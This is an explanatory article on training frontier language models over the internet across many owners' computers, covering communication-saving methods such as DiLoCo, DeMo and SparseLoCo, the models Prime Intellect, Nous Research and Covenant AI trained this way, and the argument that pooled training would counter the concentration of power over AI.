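# Decentralized Training of Frontier AI Models as a Strategy Against the Concentration of Power

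## How one model can be trained on computers far apart

Decentralized training uses computers that belong to many owners and are connected over the ordinary internet to train one large AI model. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, promote it as a way to keep the most capable AI open and prevent a few companies from controlling it.

The chips that train a large model have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Inside a data center, they can do so over links of around 400 gigabits per second. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, which is several thousand times slower. Most decentralized training methods are designed to cope with this gap.

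### Why the chips normally sit in one building

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. The model receives a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions. This list of changes is the gradient. An optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into updates, shifts the parameters slightly, and the process repeats with the next batch.

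Training on a single chip would take far too long, so developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and give each copy a different part of the batch, a method called data parallelism. Each copy computes a gradient from its share of the text. The copies then exchange and average their gradients, and all make the same update, so they stay identical. The gradient has one number for every parameter, so the amount of data exchanged grows with the size of the model, and the exchange repeats after every batch.

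In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI calculated how long gradient exchanges would take over a home internet connection for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 21 trillion bits. Each node (one participating computer or small cluster) has to send and receive that much, which takes about 8 days in total at 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Epoch AI also calculated that keeping each exchange under ten minutes on such a connection would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

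There are two obvious ways to bring the figure down, exchanging less often and sending less each time. Suppose that each node trains by itself for 500 steps between exchanges, which the DiLoCo method described below permits. The 235,000 exchanges become 470, and the 5,000 years become a little under 11. Suppose also that the nodes round each number from 32 bits to 4. An exchange then takes about a day instead of eight, and all 470 of them take around 16 months. (Epoch AI's text credits 8-bit and 4-bit numbers with a saving of two to four times. Counted from 32 bits, the saving is four or eight times.)

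The sixteen-month figure counts only the time spent sending data. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that one training step of a 671-billion-parameter model takes about 20 seconds when enough chips share the work, so 500 steps take under three hours. The chips would then wait a day for the exchange to finish, leaving them idle about nine-tenths of the time. In the researchers' simulations, a model of this size with an exchange every 300 steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second, nearly thirty times the speed of the home line, to keep the chips busy even half the time.

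The sum also leaves out memory. Under data parallelism every node holds the whole model, which here takes about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, before counting the optimizer's own records. The sum also assumes that the two savings work together at this size and don't reduce the model's quality, though each can. Epoch AI noted in December 2025 that developers had not yet tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, used 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers, which cut communication by a factor of 400, compared with the 4,000 assumed above.

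The arithmetic omits one point in the method's favor, which is that a program can send part of the data while the chips keep computing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) does this, exchanging different subsets of the parameters at different times as 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts the total reduction in bandwidth at about 100 times. Overall, the arithmetic supports training across scattered servers with good commercial connections much better than training across home computers.

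### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method that most later systems build on. The name is short for distributed low-communication training.

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, each of $k$ nodes copies the shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$. It then takes $H$ steps alone, on its own portion of the data, with AdamW. This is the standard optimizer for language models, and it scales each parameter's step according to the recent history of that parameter's gradients. Node $i$ finishes with its own weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$, different from everyone else's. The nodes then compare where they started with where they ended, and average the differences:

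$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

These differences are what the nodes exchange, once in $H$ steps. Douillard and colleagues treat the average as if it were itself a gradient and call it the outer gradient, though Charles and colleagues point out that in general it is not the gradient of any function. The last part of the round is an outer step, which updates the shared weights with a rule called Nesterov momentum:

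$$m^{(t)} = \beta\, m^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}$$

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \beta\, m^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is a running total of earlier rounds in which older contributions fade. If the nodes keep moving in the same direction, the total grows and the shared weights move faster in that direction. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.7 and the momentum $\beta$ to 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to a plain average of the nodes' weights. This older method, called federated averaging, did noticeably worse in their tests.

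The main DiLoCo experiment used a model of 150 million parameters, eight nodes and $H = 500$. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing and an exchange at every step. DiLoCo also tolerated problems that would arise in a network of strangers' computers. When each node failed to report half of the time, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent, and nodes could join or leave during the run with little effect beyond the computing they added or removed. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent.

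In the same experiment, a single copy of the model that made eight times as many updates, one after another, reached a better perplexity than DiLoCo, 14.72. It used the same amount of computing as the eight DiLoCo nodes but took eight times as long. DiLoCo is therefore faster but wastes some computing and data. Douillard and colleagues listed this waste among its limits, along with diminishing returns beyond eight nodes and the assumption that all nodes run at the same speed.

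Charles and colleagues measured the waste more carefully. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on nodes that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and held the total amount of text fixed, so each node got less text when there were more nodes. With eight nodes, the final loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. Two nodes did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test eight nodes at 4 or 10 billion.

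Small percentages of loss can stand for a lot of computing, since loss falls slowly as models grow. From these results Epoch AI calculated that going from one node to eight does about as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extended the estimate to 10,000 nodes and got a factor of 6, which is what comes out if every further eightfold increase costs another 1.5. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data is a little harsher:

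$$L \approx 19.226\, N^{-0.0985} M^{0.0116}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $M$ the number of nodes. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it did in their experiments, the formula gives a factor of about 1.6 at eight nodes and nearly 9 at 10,000. Neither large number deserves much trust. No data point behind them has more than eight nodes, and the formula ignores the fact that the penalty shrank as the models grew. A sixfold penalty would be expensive without being fatal, provided that a network could find six times the chips.

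### DeMo and DisTrO: sending less at every step

Nous Research's nodes instead exchange data after every step, as in a data center, but send very little each time. Because they exchange data so often, their copies of the model never drift apart.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe how. Many optimizers keep a momentum, a running total of recent gradients that smooths out the noise of single batches. Normally all copies hold the same momentum, because they average their gradients first. In DeMo (short for decoupled momentum) each node $i$ keeps its own momentum $M_i$ and adds only its own gradient $G_i$:

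$$M_i \leftarrow \beta M_i + G_i$$

The node then cuts $M_i$ into blocks, typically 64 by 64 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. This transform, familiar from image compression, rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The node picks the $k$ patterns with the largest weights in each block and sends only those. Call the selection $q_i$. Next it subtracts from its momentum some fraction $c$ of what it has just sent:

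$$q_i = \text{Top-}k\left(\text{DCT}(M_i)\right), \qquad M_i \leftarrow M_i - c\,\text{DCT}^{-1}(q_i)$$

Whatever the node did not send stays in $M_i$ and adds up over later steps until it is large enough to be selected and sent. Finally, the nodes average the selections, reverse the transform, and all apply the same update. In the version Peng and colleagues describe in detail, the update uses only the sign of each resulting number.

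In tests, the transform and the subtraction each improved training. Without the transform, selecting a few numbers would change only a few parameters. A wave pattern covers its whole block, so a few patterns change every parameter in it. When the subtraction was left out, nodes kept sending nearly the same entries.

On a model of about one billion parameters, DeMo sent 16 patterns out of every 4,096, which took 55 megabytes per step, compared with 2,417 megabytes for standard training with AdamW. The DeMo model scored slightly higher on three simple benchmarks. However, that comparison used recommended settings for AdamW. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly on a smaller model, it beat DeMo at an equal number of updates.

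A second limit, which matters more for a network of thousands of nodes, is that each node has to download more as the network grows, because different nodes pick different patterns. The amount each node uploads stays fixed. With 32 patterns per block and eight nodes, the upload shrank 128-fold but the download only 16-fold. Peng and colleagues say they designed DeMo mainly for a small number of distant data centers, with ordinary data parallelism inside each.

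DisTrO (for "distributed training over-the-internet") is Nous Research's wider family of such optimizers. It builds on DeMo, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*. The company announced DisTrO in August 2024, three months before the DeMo paper, in Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues' *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (2024). The report gave results but left the description of the method for later.

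In the first test, the team trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens, using 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a full copy of the model. With standard training, every chip had to receive 74.4 gigabytes per step. With DisTrO, this fell to 86.8 megabytes, 857 times less. The final loss was also lower, 2.373 against 2.449, but the run took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. These results are decent evidence that sending so much less data did not badly damage a model of this size. They are weak evidence that DisTrO trains better, because the team carried over its AdamW settings without further tuning, and tuned AdamW later beat DeMo.

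The announcement also discussed home connections with speeds of 100 megabits per second down and 10 up, figures that come from a calculation. In the test, each chip downloaded 86.8 megabytes per step, 2.8 from each of the 31 other chips. At 100 megabits per second, each download would take about 7 seconds, or about 48 hours over the 25,000 steps. The whole test finished in less than half that time, so it must have run on a faster network. In a network of a thousand nodes that all send to each other, each node would have to download about 2.8 gigabytes per step.

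Nous Research reported that models smaller than 1.2 billion parameters did not train as well with DisTrO. It did not know whether the saving would grow or shrink for larger models, but hoped it would grow. It also wrote that it did not fully understand why the method worked.

### Combining the two, and splitting the model itself

DiLoCo sends everything rarely, and DeMo sends a little constantly. Doing both at once should save far more, but the simple combination fails. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that results got much worse when DiLoCo nodes sent only their largest changes. They suspect the outer momentum, which keeps pushing in the directions of those large changes long after they arrive. Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum. Each node still takes $H$ steps with AdamW and computes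 its total change $\Delta_r$. It adds this to a private store of unsent changes $e_r$, sends the largest entries in 2-bit form, and removes them from the store:

$$e_r \leftarrow \beta e_r + \Delta_r, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_r = Q\left(\text{Top-}k(e_r)\right), \qquad e_r \leftarrow e_r - \hat{\Delta}_r$$

$Q$ rounds to 2 bits. The nodes average the $\hat{\Delta}_r$, multiply the average by a learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared weights. The store carries the remainder forward, as in DeMo. Because it accumulates past rounds, it also replaces most of what the outer momentum did.

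Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a model of 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens across eight nodes. Each total below is the size of one exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Data a node sends per exchange | Exchanges | Total per node | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
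| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | about 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo nearly matches standard training while sending roughly a nine-hundredth of the data. The ranking of methods calls for some caution, because each team's method tends to do best in that team's own tests. Peng and colleagues found DeMo better than DiLoCo when both cut the data sent by similar amounts, but DeMo does worse in the SparseLoCo tests. Two of SparseLoCo's four authors, including the lead author, work at Covenant AI, which used the method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

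Adding nodes also still raises the loss. With 50 local steps, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 at eight nodes to 2.88 at thirty-two, compared with 2.69 for standard training. DiLoCo's rose from 2.81 to 2.93. This is one of the few measurements beyond eight nodes, and the trend is in the same direction as Epoch AI's extrapolation.

In the methods described so far, each node holds a complete model. Model parallelism splits the model across nodes. In its most common form, the pipeline, one node holds the first few layers of the network, another holds the next few, and so on. A batch of text enters at the first node, which passes its intermediate results (the activations) to the second. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the same chain. The main advantage is that a consumer graphics card without enough memory for a large model can still hold part of one.

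Neighbors in the chain also have to exchange activations for every batch, because the later layers cannot start without them, so a node cannot train alone for 500 steps. The volume of data depends on the width of the layers and the amount of text, whereas data parallelism has to send something for every parameter. Epoch AI describes a result from SWARM, an early system of this type, that as layers get wider, the data to send grows in proportion to the width, while the computing grows with its square. Nodes training large models therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research, a startup that specializes in this approach, compressed the activations up to 100 times by forcing them into a much smaller space, which let it train a model with 8 billion parameters.

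The approaches can be combined. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) splits a model into stages and applies SparseLoCo to each stage separately, so that nodes holding copies of the same layers synchronize rarely and exchange little data when they do.

### Distributed is not the same as decentralized

None of these methods depends on who owns the computers. A company with five data centers can run DiLoCo between them as well as a crowd of volunteers can, and DeMo suits the company better. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) therefore asked policymakers to distinguish between distributed and decentralized training. They define distributed training as training across several physically distant pools of chips, coordinated by one central entity. Decentralized training uses chips contributed by a community and has no central coordinating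 entity.

They also distinguish two ways in which a distributed system can still be centralized. It is algorithmically centralized if the nodes synchronize through a single server, and operationally centralized if an organization assigns the work, monitors the nodes and manages the resources. A system with neither would be a peer-to-peer network, closer in design to a blockchain such as Ethereum than to a data center. New nodes could join without anyone's approval, other nodes would check their work with cryptographic proofs, and the training run would continue if any one machine failed.

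According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol was fully decentralized in this sense by July 2025, though Prime Intellect had named that as a goal. They nevertheless classify INTELLECT-1 as decentralized because many parties in many places supplied its chips. In practice, then, the term includes runs where many parties own the hardware but an organization still coordinates the work.

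## The models trained so far by Prime Intellect, Nous Research and others

Between late 2024 and early 2026, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI trained models of 10 to 106 billion parameters, most of them over the internet. Some of this work was pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The rest was post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or reasoner. A group that only does post-training has to start from a pretrained model that someone else has published.

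Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. A common estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about $6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The table gives this estimate for the three pretraining runs.

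| Model | Parameters | FLOP | Stage | Who could join | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Pretraining | Approved contributors | None |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Pretraining | Approved contributors | None |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Pretraining | Anyone with a suitable server | None |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | – | Post-training | Anyone, but only to generate text | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) |
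| Hermes 4.3 | 36 billion | – | Post-training | 24 nodes in data centers, owners not named | Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | – | Post-training | Nobody (one cluster) | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) |

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals lent the chips, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024). The run started with 4 nodes and never had more than 14 at once. Each node was a server with eight H100 chips, not a home computer. The nodes were in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia, with connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between them.

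Exchanging changes only once every 100 steps cut communication by a factor of 100, and sending 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers cut it by another factor of 4, which gives the 400-fold saving mentioned earlier. A round of 100 steps took 38 minutes (2,280 seconds). When nodes on all three continents took part, the exchange afterwards took a median of 469 seconds, so the chips were busy 83 percent of the time. With nodes only in the United States, the exchange took 103 seconds and the chips were busy 96 percent of the time.

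Nodes joined and left throughout. When a new one arrived, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. The run coped with single departures, but 4 of 12 nodes once dropped out together, which threatened the stability of the training, and the team restarted from a saved copy. In Google DeepMind's small DiLoCo experiment, each node had failed to report half of the time with little harm, so the real run was more sensitive to lost nodes than the experiment suggested.

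Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with models that Meta trained in data centers and published in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
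|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 did about as well as LLaMA-7B, which was trained with 30 percent less compute, and worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with 40 percent more. If training over the internet didn't reduce quality, one would expect INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, to score between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. It did on two of the tests, though closer to LLaMA-7B, and on HellaSwag it scored below both. The training text also differed, so the scores don't show how much of the shortfall came from training over the internet. More than half of INTELLECT-1's text came from a collection filtered for educational content, which may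 explain why it did relatively well on the exam questions.

During post-training, Prime Intellect also used the output probabilities of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger, centrally trained model, to improve INTELLECT-1.

### Psyche and Consilience 40B

Prime Intellect organized the INTELLECT-1 run itself, while Nous Research built Psyche, a network in which a program called the coordinator organizes the runs. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the coordinator is a smart contract on the Solana blockchain. Many independent computers run a smart contract and keep matching records of the results, so no single company can quietly change or stop it.

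The coordinator keeps the list of participating nodes and moves the run from one phase to the next. It also supplies random numbers that determine which text each node trains on and which nodes act as witnesses. Witnesses confirm that the other nodes have shared their results, and if too few of them do so, the run pauses. Nodes compress their results with DisTrO and send them directly to each other, not through the blockchain. Nodes join or leave between stretches of training, which might be 500 steps long, so an owner can withdraw a server at fairly short notice when someone offers more money for it.

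A blockchain can record that a node sent something, but not whether the node did the work honestly. To check the work, Nous Research gives the same text to two nodes and compares their results. Even honest nodes return slightly different numbers, because chips round differently and the nodes' copies of the model differ very slightly. The checking program therefore has to allow some difference, which Nous Research measures in three ways because an attacker could get around any single measure. Too strict a tolerance makes the network reject honest nodes, while too loose a tolerance lets an attacker push the model steadily in some direction. Nous Research had a theoretical design but called a practical version "still an open problem", and its Psyche network began with approved nodes only.

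The first Psyche run was Consilience 40B. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports test results for a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6 percent of the plan. That version got 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing, and scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven of the paper's tests despite using almost five times as much compute.

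The weak result is partly excusable because the model was early in a very long training plan, and Nous Research had deliberately chosen broad training text over text that raises test scores and had decided to skip the usual final phase on high-quality data. Even so, INTELLECT-1 had learned more from less compute. Consilience is therefore good evidence that a 40-billion-parameter run can keep going over the internet, but it gives little evidence that the resulting model will be worth having.

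Nous Research then changed its plans. It wrote in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had verified that training at this size works over internet connections, and that the company was "moving from provability to performance". It did not give the test scores as a reason for the change. It now planned to run small experiments to find a better mix of training text, and meanwhile to post-train a base model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

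### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took roughly $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet up to then. It was also more open, since contributors needed no approval and registered on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for supplying computing to AI projects.

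The hardware requirement still kept most people out, because Covenant AI expected each node to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run, but the system used contributions from at most 20 nodes in any round. The average was 16.9 nodes, or about 135 chips at eight per node. About 24 nodes were usually active, so a spare could replace any that dropped out.

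The nodes used SparseLoCo, which made each data exchange more than 146 times smaller. They worked for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. Their connections downloaded at most 500 megabits per second and uploaded at most 110. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had needed about eight minutes per exchange.

Because strangers could join, Covenant AI needed a way to check their work, and its system, Gauntlet, does this without repeating it. A program called a validator takes a small batch of text $B$ and measures the model's loss on it before and after applying node $r$'s contribution:

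$$s_r(B) = L(\theta; B) - L(\theta_r'; B)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current shared model and $\theta_r'$ is the same model with the contribution added. A positive score means the contribution made the model better at predicting $B$. Measuring this takes far less computation than the node's own 30 training steps. To save more computation, the validator tests only some nodes in each round and keeps a running ranking of all nodes.

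A node could still copy another node's contribution and get a good score. Gauntlet therefore computes the score twice, once on the text assigned to the node and once on other text. A node that trained on its assigned text should have improved the model more on that text. If the improvement is larger on the other text, the node gets a negative score. Gauntlet also rescales every contribution to a typical size before averaging, so that no single node can dominate the result. Because Gauntlet tests whether a contribution helps on average, one that contains sabotage could still pass.

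Anyone with the hardware could join the run, but parts of it were still centralized. The validator chose which contributions counted, and all nodes exchanged data through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI's team also adjusted the training during the run, extending the learning rate schedule because fewer nodes took part than expected and later lowering another learning rate when progress stalled.

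Lidin and colleagues compared the model with earlier internet-trained models and with two trained on conventional clusters, LLaMA-2-70B from Meta and K2 from the open research project LLM360. They gave the models no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's scores are lower here than in the earlier table. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Model | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
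|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience 40B | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 (65 billion) | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and lost on the other five, mostly by small margins. This is a respectable result given that LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.8 times as much compute, and it is much better than Consilience's. The researchers suspect that their model fell behind because of differences in training text and recipe, not because of the network. Those differences could also explain its two wins, since Covenant AI could draw on several more years of work on choosing good training text.

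LLaMA-2-70B was almost three years old when Covenant-72B appeared, and Lidin and colleagues did not compare their model with open models from 2025 or 2026. IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, allows a rough comparison. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 64.7. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 83.4 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is less than half the size and was released a year earlier. The two teams may have used different test settings, but the gap is wide. Covenant-72B shows that an open network can train a model roughly as good as one trained in a data center in 2023, but it was well behind the open models of its own time.

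In 2026, the volunteer project CrowdGPT was preparing a much smaller experiment, a model of about 657 million parameters that participants' own computers would train together. According to the *Crowd-v1* model card, the published weights are random numbers, so the model can't produce coherent text until the volunteers train it.

### INTELLECT-2 and reinforcement learning

After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that suits scattered computers much better. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question, and a program checks which answers are right. Training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

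Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which in INTELLECT-2 took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights. The computers that generate attempts don't need to exchange anything with each other. Each one downloads the current model, generates attempts at its own speed, and uploads the text. Slow machines can contribute too, and consumer graphics cards can do this work.

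The only large transfer was the updated model, which had to be sent to every contributor. The model was 62 gigabytes, and sending it took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting, contributors kept working with a version two or more updates old. Jaghouar and colleagues had first tried this on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, where training on attempts from versions up to four updates old worked as well as training on fresh ones.

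Prime Intellect decentralized most of the computing for INTELLECT-2 but kept most of the control. It updated the weights on its own trusted cluster and ran the servers that assigned tasks and distributed the model.

Contributors were unknown and had reasons to cheat, for example by using a smaller model. To catch this, Prime Intellect used a method called TOPLOC. While generating text, each contributor's program records a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then feeds the finished text through the real model and compares the fingerprints. Checking the text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model has to write text one token at a time but can read a finished text all at once. The validator also checks only a random sample of files, which contributors can't predict.

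Other checks covered other tricks:

- A formula based on the contributor's address picked the problems, so nobody could choose easy ones.
- The validator rejected answers that broke off at an unlikely point, since shorter answers are cheaper to produce.
- It looked at how probable the real model found each token, which would reveal that a small model had written the text and the large one had only processed it afterwards.

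If a file failed, the system penalized the contributor and expelled them from the run. This check offers a stronger guarantee than Psyche or Gauntlet, but it works only for generated text. No check on a gradient takes as little computation, because confirming a gradient exactly means repeating the training step.

INTELLECT-2 was hardly better than the model it started from, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. Its score on a programming test rose from 66.1 to 67.8. It gained 0.1 points on AIME 2025 and lost 1.9 on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

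Kryś and colleagues report, however, that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B on independent benchmarks, citing *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). They add that the cause is unclear. It could be the decentralized method or a weakness of reinforcement learning as many teams practice it.

The second explanation looks more likely. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a range of reasoning models under the same conditions, most reinforcement learning methods brought only modest gains, far below what their developers had reported. On small tests, changing the random seed alone moved a model's score by 5 to 15 points. Jaghouar and colleagues also suggest that QwQ-32B had already been through so much reinforcement learning that little was left to gain. They found it less stable to train than a similar model without that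 earlier training. Running the same training twice, once in a data center and once over the internet, would settle the matter.

### Hermes 4.3, INTELLECT-3 and Prime Intellect's change of business

Nous Research did run such a comparison, though with a different kind of post-training. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes how the company trained ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B twice, once conventionally with AdamW and once with DisTrO on 24 Psyche nodes in different data centers. The nodes exchanged data while they computed, so the exchange added no time. The Psyche version scored better on a set of tests, and Nous Research made it the official release. It also published the other version so outsiders can compare the two.

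This comparison is the most direct evidence so far that training over the internet need not harm a model's quality. But it is only one pair of runs, and they differed in optimizer as well as location, so the better scores may come from the optimizer's settings or from chance. Post-training also changes a model far less than pretraining does. The result is consistent with Consilience's lack of a good model to start from.

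INTELLECT-3, trained in late 2025, is the strongest model in the series and the only one that Prime Intellect trained without outside contributors. According to the company's *INTELLECT-3* announcement, it trained the model for two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips. The model has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 90.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 88.0 percent on AIME 2025, and a programming score 8 percentage points above Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air.

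INTELLECT-2, Hermes 4.3 and INTELLECT-3 all started from base models that Chinese companies had trained centrally and then published. So the two companies best known for decentralized training came to depend on large developers for pretraining, the most expensive stage.

Prime Intellect also changed how it described its purpose. Rowe (2024) reported in Fortune that the company had just raised $5.5 million for a platform to pool surplus computing power from around the world, so that researchers could build open models together. After the first run, the company said in *INTELLECT-1 Release* that it would scale the approach up to frontier models by expanding its network and finding new ways to reward contributors.

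When Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-3 a year later, it did not mention decentralized training as a method or a goal. It offered the model through a paid API and planned to host reinforcement learning for customers who don't want to run the hardware themselves. It kept the asynchronous training it had developed for scattered contributors, because the technique also keeps chips busy inside a single cluster. Prime Intellect still objects to a world that depends on a few companies' closed models, but its remedy is now to give many companies the tools to post-train their own, which doesn't require anyone to pool their computers.

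## The argument that pooled computing would spread power over AI

When Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, it presented pooled training as a step toward "preventing the consolidation of AI capabilities within a few organizations". In the technical report, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that computing power and research ability are concentrating in a small number of companies and states, and that this speeds up as training gets more expensive. They granted that centralization is efficient and requires less coordination, but objected that it creates points of control that someone could capture or misuse.

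Nous Research also worries that if only large corporations can build advanced models, the models will follow a closed organization's idea of how AI should behave. According to the blogger Stephen Downes's summary of an interview with Quesnelle, one of the researchers behind DeMo and DisTrO, Quesnelle is less afraid of a rogue superintelligence than of a "tiny elite" that controls what billions of people see and hear.

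The case for pooling as a remedy has five premises:

1. Whoever controls the computing for training controls the most capable AI, and this computing is concentrating.
2. Open models are the best counterweight, but their developers need comparable computing to keep up.
3. Pooling can gather that much computing.
4. A pooled run is not itself under the control of a few people.
5. Wide access to the resulting model spreads power.

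The argument needs all five.

### Does control follow computing?

The argument's premise, as Toth and Oprisa (2026) put it in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, is that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." This is plausible because very few organizations can afford such clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a ten-gigawatt cluster, which companies might want by 2030, would cost about $90 billion to build, plus $150 billion for the servers.

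But computing alone doesn't decide who has the best model. Consilience 40B used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and performed worse. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. A large cluster helps, but a startup would be unlikely to come second if the ranking depended only on cluster size.

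### Open models without pooling

Kimi K3.1 Pro also weakens the claim that open models need a new source of computing. Moonshot trained the model without a pool of contributors and has since published its weights for anyone to download.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

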